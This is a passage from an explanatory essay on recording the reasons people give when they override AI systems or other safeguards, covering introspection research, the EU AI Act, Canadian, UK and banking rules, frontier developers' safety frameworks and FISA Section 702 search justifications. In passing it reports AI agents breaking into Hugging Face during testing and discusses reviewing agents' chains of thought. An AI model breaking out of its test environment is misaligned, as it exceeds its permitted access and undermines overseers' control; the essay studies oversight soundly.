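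Nisbett and Wilson also discuss earlier experiments on emergencies, in which people were less likely to help a stranger if others were present. No matter how the experimenters asked, participants said the other people had made no difference. The situation is uncomfortably similar to a manager giving approval while a product lead waits on the line.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own actions by picking a plausible cause from what everyone knows about why people do things, rather than by looking inward. In several studies, outsiders who had only read a description of the situation gave much the same explanations as the people who had been in it. If that applied to the manager, a stranger's guess about why she approved the request would be about as good as her own answer.

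The stocking study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Ben Newell and David Shanks objected in 2014 that the shoppers probably looked at the pairs from left to right and stuck with the last one if it seemed no worse than the others. A shopper who did that could truthfully say that she chose on quality, as far as she could judge it, and that position itself didn't matter to her. The researchers had asked her about position, which would have affected her choice only through the order in which she looked at the pairs.

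A later experiment is harder to explain away because people gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published it in 2005 as *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

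Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases, and in no more than 26% when the count included people who claimed afterwards to have suspected something. The rest explained why they had preferred a face they had rejected a few seconds earlier, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers found no real difference between these explanations and those for genuine choices in how specific, emotional or certain they were. The effect is now called *choice blindness*.

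A manager won't forget whether she approved or refused, and switching off a filter matters more to her than a stranger's face does. But the last result still applies. People gave made-up reasons with as much confidence and detail as real ones, and an interviewer tends to believe a witness who is confident and gives details.

### Knowing how it ended

Interviews also happen after everyone has learned the outcome. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff tested how knowing the outcome affects judgment. His participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who weren't told what happened gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory was 21.3% among those who weren't told what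 happened and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

All the participants had read the same description. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew the outcome to answer as they would have done without knowing it, and they still rated that outcome as too likely. Knowing the outcome may therefore also influence reviewers who promise to judge a decision only on what was known at the time.

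Hindsight affects memory as well as judgement. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict what would come of President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. If someone misused the system at 18:50, the manager may sincerely remember having doubts, and her colleague on the safety team may remember a firmer warning than he gave.

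Everyone now knows that the boy at Kenwood had no gun, so the principal's call looks reckless and the cancellation looks sound. If the boy had been carrying one, a reviewer with the same timeline and interviews would probably ask why three officials had dismissed the alert in under two minutes, and would praise the principal for double-checking.

### What to ask, and when

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They agreed that people often invent explanations, but thought this depended on what the researcher asked for. In their account, a person can accurately report what she is attending to while she thinks aloud, and to some extent just afterwards, while she still remembers it. She can't report something she never noticed, such as the effect of a stocking's position. If the researcher asks *why*, or asks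 long after the event, she will infer what she can't report, as Nisbett and Wilson had found.

Later evidence supports part of this. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined 94 studies in 2011 and found that people who thought aloud did a task about as well as people who stayed silent, but people who had to explain themselves as they worked performed differently. So thinking aloud can give a fairly faithful record of a decision, but asking people for reasons while they are deciding may change what they decide.

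By this standard, the principal's account is better than it might appear. She described opening the link, enlarging the image, trying to reach the safety staff and noticing the text, which are the sort of details a person attends to and can recall. Her account would be weaker if she had offered a general motive, such as always putting students' safety first. But she gave the account after the incident had become national news, and she knew which answer would look better.

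The agents' chains of thought are the closest thing in these reviews to thinking aloud, because the models generated them while working and not in answer to an investigator. The comparison is loose, since nobody can be sure that a model's written reasoning reflects what determined its behaviour. Even so, Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 such transcripts from agents and nothing similar from the people who restarted the test.

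A reviewer at the invented company could follow Ericsson and Simon's advice by asking the manager "What was on your screen when the phone rang?" and "What did the product lead say first?" rather than "Why did you approve this?", which invites her to justify her decision. The first two questions are about things she noticed, and the reviewer can check some of the answers against the log and the messages.

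The reviewer should also interview the manager soon, but this can be difficult. The Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education's *Response to Department of Legislative Services Budget Analysis* (2026) explains why its investigations take so long. School systems hand over documents in stages, sometimes over years, and investigators have to read them before some interviews so that they know what to ask. An interview may need four or five people in the room, including lawyers and union representatives, and a change of lawyer can add months. These delays protect people or improve the questions, but they also give witnesses more time to forget. A short statement the next morning would preserve some details the manager might otherwise forget, and the reviewer could hold the longer interview after reading everything else.

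## What must be written down when someone overrides an AI system?

A rule could have made the manager write down her reasons at 18:42, before she knew how the test would end. Few of the rules that cover AI systems would have done so. Most require a log of the act, some require a name as well, and only a handful require the reason. (Some surveillance laws do require one for every database search.)

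### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires detailed record-keeping for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a regulated product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device.

The duties do not apply yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Many web pages still give August 2026, which was the starting date before the EU amended the law.

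Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its life. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider (the company that supplies it) monitor it after sale, and helping the deployer (the organisation that uses it) monitor it in operation. For most systems, the article doesn't list what an entry must contain, and it doesn't mention overrides. A provider could reasonably decide to log them, since a recruitment system whose recommendations staff keep rejecting may well have a fault. But "event" means much the same here as in NIST's catalogue, so a provider could log every override without recording any reasons.

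The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for instance by their faces. The logs of these systems must include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item depends on Article 14, which generally forbids a deployer to act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose one officer confirms a match and the other rejects it because the man in the picture is too tall. The log must name both officers because both took part in the verification. It doesn't have to include the second officer's reason for rejecting the match, although that was the most useful information the officer had.

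Article 14 also requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output and stop the system safely. Overseers don't have to give a reason for doing so. That is defensible, because someone who urgently needs to stop a system shouldn't have to write an explanation first. A duty to explain overrides but not acceptances would also make accepting an output the easier choice, and Article 14 separately requires that overseers be made aware of people's tendency to rely too much on a machine. Neither concern would rule out asking for a one-sentence explanation an hour later.

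Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If these duties had applied to the invented company, it could have deleted its three entries from 12 March on 12 September. The duties cover only logs that the system generates automatically, so they wouldn't cover the engineer's chat messages. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which should at least make it possible to find out who was entitled to override the system.

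*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at the travel technology company Amadeus, classifies the ways a company can fall short of the Act and shows how one might turn the requirements into a checklist. Its mandatory log fields are the system's identity, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. It also includes a check that an overseer can disregard, override and reverse an output quickly enough. A company could pass both checks without recording why anyone overrode the system. The list of fields is the engineers' interpretation, since Article 12 sets no such list for most systems, but it shows how easily a careful reader of the Act can leave out the reason for an override.

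Others expect more from the same articles. In the June 2026 thread *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform, a contributor imagined a clinician overriding a confident AI recommendation.

The contributor argued that six months after an override, many organisations could show that it had happened, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, what confidence the system had reported or which version of the model was running. Another contributor predicted that the Act would make such reconstruction "the real bar". Neither Article 12 nor Article 14 sets that standard, and the first contributor has a trademarked framework for such records. One good technical point in the thread is that some facts, such as whether the clinician could still have reversed the action, exist only at the moment of decision. If the software doesn't capture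 them then, keeping the log for longer won't recover them.

Technical standards may settle some of this. European standards bodies have been drafting a standard on logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1), and there is an international draft on logging by AI systems (ISO/IEC 24970). A draft has no special legal force. But once the Commission has accepted a finished standard and published its reference, a company that follows it can presume it meets the parts of the Act the standard covers. So a standard that included a reason field for overrides would matter a good deal, even though the Act doesn't require one.

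The Act does require reasons elsewhere. A provider that thinks its Annex III system isn't high-risk must document that assessment before selling the system. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether this right covers overrides. If a loan officer rejects a favourable score and refuses the loan, the bank could argue that it didn't base the decision on the score, so the applicant has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The applicant could answer that the officer started from the score and departed from it. Even if she wins, the bank can write its explanation after she asks for it.

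### Canada asks whether overrides are logged

Canada's federal government asks its departments about overrides. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a compulsory questionnaire for departments that automate administrative decisions, with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Departments complete it when they start designing a system and again before they put it into use, and they must publish the final results.

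GCcollab, a wiki for Canadian public servants, has a copy of the questions. Question 12.3.1 asks whether there is a process to "log the instances when overrides were performed", and the answer is yes or no. Question 12.8 asks whether the audit trail will show who the authorised decision-maker is. The section on procedural fairness then asks whether the system can produce reasons for its decisions or recommendations, but has no question about a person's reasons for overriding it. A department could answer yes to everything and still have a record that includes the system's reasons but not those of the official who overrode it.

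Elsewhere the questionnaire does require a department to explain itself if it won't test how the system performs for different groups of people, has excluded certain data, or doesn't collect feedback from users. These are decisions about a whole project, which a department makes a few times and can discuss properly. But an official may override a system dozens of times a week, and the Riyadh hospitals suggest what that many compulsory explanations would look like.

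The answers affect a project's score. The risk questions are worth up to 169 points and the mitigation questions up to 77. A department with at least 80% of the mitigation points gets 15% off its risk score. For example, a project that scores 90 for risk has 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III, "high impact". The deduction lowers its score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, which has lighter requirements. This gives departments an incentive to log overrides, but logging is not a condition of using the system, since a department can lose 15 mitigation points and still qualify for the deduction.

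### The UK asks how the human was involved

Under British data protection law, people have extra rights when a significant decision about them is "solely automated", meaning that no human had any real part in it. A new version of these rules took effect on 5 February 2026, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has published draft guidance on them (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*, 2026). The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026). In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe says it expects the final guidance later in the year, with a statutory code of practice to follow.

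A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) says that, for involvement to be meaningful, the person should review the decision in time to affect the outcome, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits and consider the relevant facts. This applies to every decision, so checking an occasional sample isn't enough. The draft also says, "You should keep a record of how the human was involved in the decision."

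In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement, and "should" marks what the regulator expects of an organisation that wants to comply. The record covers how the person was involved, not why she decided as she did, so "Reviewed the file for nine minutes and changed the outcome" would probably be enough.

ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that when the ICO met stakeholders for its work on recruitment, a key challenge for employers was showing that human involvement was more than a token. This is hardest when reviewers agree with the system. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes earlier ICO advice that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. An Amsterdam court similarly found that Uber staff played little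 more than a symbolic part in some dismissals. An override changes the outcome, which is itself good evidence of human involvement, so British employers have more reason to document agreements than overrides.

The provisions on automated decisions oddly require an organisation to explain a decision made solely by a system, but not one a manager makes by overriding the system after a proper review. For a solely automated decision, ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that the organisation "must provide a concise explanation for the rationale" behind the decision about that person. It should also have an audit trail of the key decision points and understand why the system didn't prefer any alternatives it considered. These duties don't apply once a manager has properly reviewed and overridden the system, because the decision is no longer solely automated. Other law, such as employment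 law, may still require her to explain it.

After a solely automated decision, the person affected can ask for a human to review it. Here too, the ICO says organisations should record how the human reviewed the decision. They should also monitor the outcomes, because if reviewers keep changing the system's decisions, the system may have a fault. The reviewers' reasons would help to find the fault, as doctors' comments did with faulty hospital alerts.

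### American banks had a rule about reasons, and lost it

Bank supervisors have thought about overrides for longer than most regulators. Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default, and experienced loan officers sometimes judge a borrower more accurately than the model. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and another US regulator issued guidance on models, known as SR 11-7, which recognised that staff would sometimes ignore, alter or reverse a model's output. SR 11-7 said that banks should "evaluate the reasons for overrides" and track how the overridden cases turned out. It added that a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, was often a sign that the model needed revising.

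American regulators replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, has no passage on overrides. Its short section on documentation mentions only that good records can support "the tracking of recommendations, responses, and exceptions". The regulators still expect "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. They also suggest that banks document and justify the adjustments they make when customising a model they have bought, but this doesn't cover a loan officer who rejects a single score.

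SR 26-2 also covers something close to a safeguard bypass. Banks normally validate a model (check that it works) before first using it, but the guidance accepts that an "urgent business need" may lead a bank to use one earlier. "The launch is tomorrow" would be a typical example. Sound practice is then to pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them and consider extra controls, such as limits on how far staff can rely on the model. These precautions are sensible, but the guidance doesn't suggest recording who judged the need to be urgent, or why.

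Even these suggestions have little force. The document says that it sets no enforceable standards and that failing to follow it won't lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that result from poor model management. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving", so it doesn't cover a bank's chatbot. *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by CRA, a consultancy that advises banks, reports that the regulators plan to ask for information about the excluded systems.

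Some supervisors elsewhere require more. When banks produce credit ratings with their own models, CBB, the central bank of Bahrain, requires them to identify each override, name the staff responsible for approving overrides and track separately how the overridden ratings perform. CBUAE, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, goes further and requires that overrides be "documented, justified and approved at the appropriate authority level".

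| Rule | The override | The approver | The reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| US guidance, 2011 | Track and analyse it | Not specified | Evaluate it |
| US guidance, 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| CBB | Identify it and track its performance | Identify who is responsible | Not mentioned |
| CBUAE | Document it | At the appropriate level | Justify it |

The Emirati rule also requires people to read the reasons. The teams that build and validate the model must analyse why staff override it and work out whether the model is at fault, and the bank must report overrides to senior management and the board. When business staff want to override a model, the risk management department must review the override before it takes effect. Doctors wrote useful comments under conditions much more like these than like a comment box that nobody reads.

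It may also teach people what not to write. The same rulebook says a bank must not ignore an approved model's outputs, even when they fall short of its commercial expectations. An officer who wants to override a score because the client is valuable knows this reason is forbidden and will look for another.

For hospital software, HL7's *Electronic Health Record System Functional Model, Release 2.1.1*, a draft standard, similarly includes capturing the "reasons for the override" of medication alerts. An entry such as "Physician Approved Override" would presumably satisfy it, even though it doesn't explain why the physician overrode the alert.

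### Laws for the most powerful models

These rules would have had little effect on the invented company's misuse filter, because a general chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system under the AI Act and the company isn't a bank. The more relevant rules are the ones for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, contains the fullest requirement to give reasons. It is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a developer sends a report to the EU's AI Office before it releases a model that could pose risks on a large scale. One part of the report has the title "Reasons for proceeding". In it, the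 developer must:

- justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable
- describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- explain how it made the decision to proceed, including whether outsiders contributed

If the manager had answered those three points about her filter, the record would have listed the promise to switch it back on by eight as a condition, and might have mentioned the phone call. But the code applies to the release of a model, not to every change of a setting. Developers must update the report when something seriously undermines their justification. Leaving a filter off for a month on a public system might do that, but an hour's test probably wouldn't. The report goes to the AI Office, not to the public. Because the company knows a regulator will read it, the report is likely to make the best case for the release and leave out any impatience.

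American states have begun to regulate frontier developers, with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a report summarizing the assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and give the date, a short description, and the reasons the incident counts as critical.

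SB 53 requires a company that changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the company doesn't have to publish a justification for departing from the framework in a single case. A company that did depart from it would risk a penalty for breaking its own rules, or for making misleading statements about following them, so it would have a strong incentive to describe the decision as an interpretation of the framework rather than an exception. If the framework allows senior staff to make exceptions, the company complies by following the framework's procedure for making them, and SB 53 doesn't require that procedure to include written reasons.

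New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is broadly similar but has a much shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. A short deadline should produce a fresher account of what happened. It doesn't help much in establishing why someone approved the decision that led to the incident, because three days is barely long enough to identify that person.

### Who can overrule the safety team?

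The laws mostly require developers to follow their own frameworks, so what a developer must record depends heavily on what it has promised to record.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews dangerous capabilities and safeguards. The group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept remaining risks. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning. The framework contains no equivalent promise for the chief executive's reasons if he disagrees with the group.

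So the record will include the advisers' reasons but may omit those of the person who can overrule them. Murati's difficulty in 2023 could also happen again, because the promise covers only what reaches the group.

The framework explicitly covers one kind of relaxation. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but it says it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Such a statement would be a rationale recorded when the company acted.

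The version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026 had a fairly thorough procedure. Staff wrote a report on a model's capabilities, and the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided together what followed from it. If they decided to go ahead, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose the board, before acting on it. They also had to include the report and any internal or external feedback. The requirement to include feedback is unusual, and it lets objections reach people above the approvers, but only if somebody wrote those objections down.

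Anthropic then rewrote the policy. The new version centers on periodic Risk Reports, which explain how the company sees its models' capabilities and the measures against misuse, and it drops the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. The reports may well contain more reasoning than the old procedure produced. But a decision to continue development that would once have broken the policy may now comply with it, in which case nobody has to request a waiver or give a reason for one.

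The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. When a model reaches a listed level of dangerous capability, Google releases it only after the appropriate governance body has judged its safety case adequate. The framework names several internal councils that may do this. It doesn't name a person who can overrule them, which could mean that nobody can or that the framework doesn't cover overruling.

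| Policy | Who decides | What it promises to put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The chief executive or someone he designates | The advisory group's decision and reasoning |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer | The capability report, which went to the board with the decision and any feedback |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An internal governance body | The safety case |

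In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before a training run continues. Most existing rules apply later, when a company is about to release a model, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. The proposal would also make companies explain their decisions before acting; usually they explain afterwards, if somebody asks. A similar requirement for tests would have forced somebody to write down, when OpenAI approved the restart of its experiments on 7 July, why it was safe to continue and how the company interpreted the outage three days earlier.

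A safety case isn't quite a record of why someone approved a project. It contains the argument for safety, which the approver may have found convincing or may not have read. An honest one also includes the evidence against, but the people who write it usually want the project to go ahead. The proposal's value for accountability depends on whether anyone can waive the safety case, and whether that person must then give a reason.

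### What regulators have punished

Two sets of fines in finance, neither involving AI, show how regulators respond when someone clicks past a warning or when the record of a decision is missing.

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. He typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order worth $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to a program that began selling the shares in pieces. The program had sold $1.4 billion before he cancelled the order, and share prices fell briefly across Europe.

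The software had warned the trader in a pop-up window containing 711 lines of alerts, but only the first 18 were visible, and he could dismiss the window without scrolling down. In May 2024 two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the bank about £61.6 million in total for weak controls, including the lack of a block that would have rejected the whole order, and for slow monitoring once the selling had started. Neither regulator fined the bank for failing to record why the trader dismissed the warnings.

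A reason field might have helped by accident. The trader had no bad motive and would probably have typed something like "selling $58m basket". If the software had shown those words next to the figure of $444 billion, he might have noticed the mistake. But if the box had accepted a full stop, as many do, he could have dismissed it as quickly as the 711 warnings. The regulators seem right to emphasise a hard block for an error of this size, because no reason could have justified the order.

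The other fines concerned records that firms had failed to keep. American brokerages must preserve written communications about their business, generally for three years. From 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that staff at many firms, including senior managers responsible for enforcing the rule, were doing business by text message and WhatsApp on personal phones, and that the firms kept no copies. JPMorgan's brokerage paid the SEC $125 million in December 2021, and JPMorgan businesses paid another $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties.

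The offence was failing to keep the messages, so the SEC didn't have to show that any of the missing ones was improper, and often nobody could have known. Such a rule is useful to investigators because a firm gains nothing by losing embarrassing messages if losing any message is punishable.

The brokerage rule requires firms to keep messages, but it doesn't require an approver to explain a decision, and it doesn't generally require firms to record phone calls. If the invented company had been a brokerage, it would have had to keep the engineer's chat message about needing the filter off for a test, provided the message concerned the firm's business, but the product lead could still have made the same call.

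## What happened when the law required a reason for every database search?

American and European lawmakers have both required a recorded reason for searches of police and intelligence databases. These searches didn't involve overriding an AI system, but the same requirement might have helped with the misuse filter, because an authorised person would have had to leave a reason that a reviewer could check.

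The American case concerns Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. If a foreign target corresponds with an American, the agencies also get the American's messages to the target. The FBI receives some of this material and can search it by name, phone number or email address. Staff must have specific facts suggesting that a search is likely to find foreign intelligence, and until 2024 they could also search for evidence of an ordinary crime.

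### Seventy thousand search terms

Since 2018 the law has required that "a record is kept of each United States person query term", according to PolicyRisk's copy of the statute, *Title 50 War and National Defense*. A query is a search, and "United States person" covers citizens and permanent residents. The FBI logged all its searches but didn't mark which were about Americans or ask staff to record why they were searching.

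The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2018), which reviews the programme every year, ruled on 18 October that this was unlawful. Its opinion described improper searches, some in very large batches. In March 2017 the FBI, against the advice of its own lawyers, ran searches using more than 70,000 identifiers linked to people with access to its buildings and computers. That December, staff ran more than 6,800 searches using Social Security numbers. A contract linguist had also looked up relatives and other FBI employees.

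The court thought there could well be other large batches of improper searches that nobody had noticed. Some FBI field offices went two years or more between visits from the Justice Department's reviewers. Staff ran about 3.1 million searches on one FBI system in 2017, and the log didn't show how many were about Americans. It also didn't record the reasons for searches, so a reviewer who spotted an American's name could only ask the employee for a reason afterwards.

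Outside lawyers whom the court had appointed to argue against the government proposed the remedy, which the government summarized in *Release of Documents Related to the 2018 FISA Section 702 Certifications*. Before looking at the contents of any messages found by a search about an American, FBI staff would write down why they had expected the search to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. The court suggested that this would cure the legal problems. It expected that writing down the reason would make staff think about the rule and give reviewers something to check.

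The government resisted. According to Lawfare, it left the FBI's record-keeping as it was and explained the operational consequences of changing it. The FBI (2018) submitted a declaration from its director on the burden of marking searches about Americans and justifying them in writing. Speed matters in this work, since investigators often run a search to learn whether a tip is worth pursuing. But the proposal was designed to add fairly little work, because a search that found nothing, or whose results nobody opened, needed no explanation.

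In July 2019 a review court upheld the ruling on records, holding that the FBI had to keep records that distinguished Americans' search terms from other people's, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. The judges did not decide whether the FBI also had to write down its reasons, but the government agreed to do so anyway. According to Georgetown Law's summary of a September 2019 ruling, the revised procedures required "a written statement of facts" before staff read the contents, and the court found that this satisfied both the statute and the Constitution.

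### Written reasons on their own

The FBI changed its search software in 2019 to collect the reasons. Serious violations continued in 2020 and 2021, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025).

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2022) describes a case in which an analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign in a single batch. The analyst said the campaign was a target of foreign influence. The Justice Department found that only eight of the search terms had strong enough links to foreign influence to meet the standard. The analyst's explanation may have been true, but a reason to investigate the campaign didn't justify searching for all of its donors.

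Part of the trouble was that, until the autumn of 2021, FBI staff could often choose a ready-made justification from the software, according to the Justice Department's later account of its reforms. The court then told the FBI to collect a reason specific to each case. Ready-made reasons were also a weakness of the hospital menus.

The FBI's own auditors have since measured how often searches followed the rules. According to an FBI statement carried by HSToday, 96% did after the reforms of 2021 and 2022, a "14% improvement" on a baseline audit, which implies a baseline of about 82%. The baseline audit covered searches from April 2020 to March 2021, when written reasons were already required.

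| Period | Written reasons | Main controls added by then | Searches that followed the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 to March 2021 | Compulsory, but often ready-made | Marking of searches about Americans | About 82% |
| July 2021 to March 2022 | Specific to the case from autumn 2021 | Section 702 data left out of searches by default; a lawyer's approval for large batches | 96% |
| April 2024 to April 2025 | Compulsory under a new statute | Approval before every search about an American, and an audit after it | 98.6% |

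These rates come from different reviewers and samples, so small differences between them mean little. The audits also don't cover the time before written reasons, so a simple before-and-after comparison isn't possible. But in the top row, with a reason field in place and not much else, nearly a fifth of the searches the auditors checked still broke the rules.

### What else changed

The improvement after 2021 has several possible causes, some unrelated to giving reasons. Until June 2021, the FBI's main system searched Section 702 data unless the user excluded it. Reversing that default prevented unintended searches. The FBI also began to require a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more search terms, and later senior approval for sensitive searches, such as those for politicians or journalists.

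In 2023 it added penalties that increase each time an employee breaks the rules through negligence. Employees who break them recklessly or on purpose face an internal investigation.

Congress put much of this into law in April 2024. An FBI supervisor or lawyer now has to approve each search about an American beforehand, and the Justice Department has to audit it within 180 days. The FBI must also record the search term, the date and who ran the search, as an ordinary access log would, along with a written statement of the specific facts behind the search.

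The inspector general's review considers written reasons together with the approvals, the new default, training, penalties and outside oversight. Its investigators interviewed 26 people, and the witnesses credited the 2024 law with at least part of the latest improvement. Most of the remaining errors were administrative mistakes, such as typos, and no longer basic misunderstandings of the standard. We would expect this change if people had started to think about the rule, but requiring a lawyer to approve each search would have the same effect.

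The number of searches fell even more sharply than the error rate. FBI staff ran nearly three million searches about Americans in the year to November 2021 and about 120,000 the year after. Many of the nearly three million were for one investigation into foreign hackers. AP's *Report finds big drop in FBI’s use of intelligence database* (2025) gives 57,094 for 2023 and 5,518 for 2024. The number rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

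Written reasons can't explain most of that fall, because they were compulsory throughout. They may still have helped by making it possible to audit every search. At 98.6% compliance, 5,518 searches would include fewer than 80 improper ones. A small team can read 5,518 explanations in a year, but nobody would have read three million.

The fall in searches may also have a downside. Several FBI and Justice Department witnesses told the inspector general that they were very worried about staff missing a threat by not running searches they ought to run. The review didn't investigate why the numbers had fallen, but an employee who has to write a statement, find a lawyer and risk a penalty has good reason to skip a search that probably won't find anything, even if the law allows it.

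### Searches that didn't count as searches

The official compliance rate was 98.9% in March 2026, according to the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The rate covers searches that the FBI had identified as being about Americans and that the Justice Department had reviewed.

Eight days earlier, the surveillance court had signed a ruling that is still secret. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* summarises other outlets' reporting on it. Analysts had been using filters to reach Americans' messages without the approvals, written justifications and records that the 2024 law requires. The court reportedly held that narrowing a set of results to one American's messages counts as a search for that person, and ordered the agencies to rebuild the filters. The Justice Department was appealing, and the outcome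 is not public.

Suppose an analyst searches for a foreign official, gets 4,000 messages, and then filters them by the email address of a professor in Ohio. She reads the same messages she would have found by searching for the professor, but the software records a search for a foreigner followed by sorting, so it doesn't require a reason. A critical article, Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, argues that such searches also escaped the audits and the annual count. If that is right, a rate of 98.9% doesn't cover them, and the analysts needn't have lied to anyone. The Seoul hospital's software missed many overrides in much the same way.

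Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance did not stop. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) explains that collection can continue until the court's latest yearly authorisation expires. Existing orders run until 17 March 2027, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. The court approves the search rules in the same yearly process, so the duty to write reasons should last at least until then.

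In late November 2026, Congress was still arguing about renewal. In April, the House had passed a bill that would have sent the written justification for every search to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026), but the Senate voted against taking it up.

The court has started reading some reasons itself. According to PCLOB, the government's own privacy oversight board, when the court approved a new category of collection on drug trafficking in April 2025, it required the government to send it random samples of searches about Americans, with the written justification and results of each. The court can use the results to check whether an analyst who expected to find a trafficker's supplier found anything of the kind.

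### Europe's milder rule

The European Union has had a broader rule since 2016. The Law Enforcement Directive sets data protection standards for police forces, prosecutors and similar bodies, and each member state must write them into its own law. Article 25 requires logs whenever somebody collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. For consultation and disclosure, the logs must "make it possible to establish the justification" as well as the date and time. As far as possible, they must also identify who consulted or disclosed the data and who received it.

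The wording is looser than a duty to type a reason for every search. The Directive's preamble suggests that one might work out the justification from the searcher's identity. If Inspector Keller is investigating a burglary and looks up the main suspect, Keller's name and the case file may be enough to explain the search. This approach resembles Fabbri and LeFevre's method for hospital records, and it works badly when an officer runs a search because somebody else asked her to.

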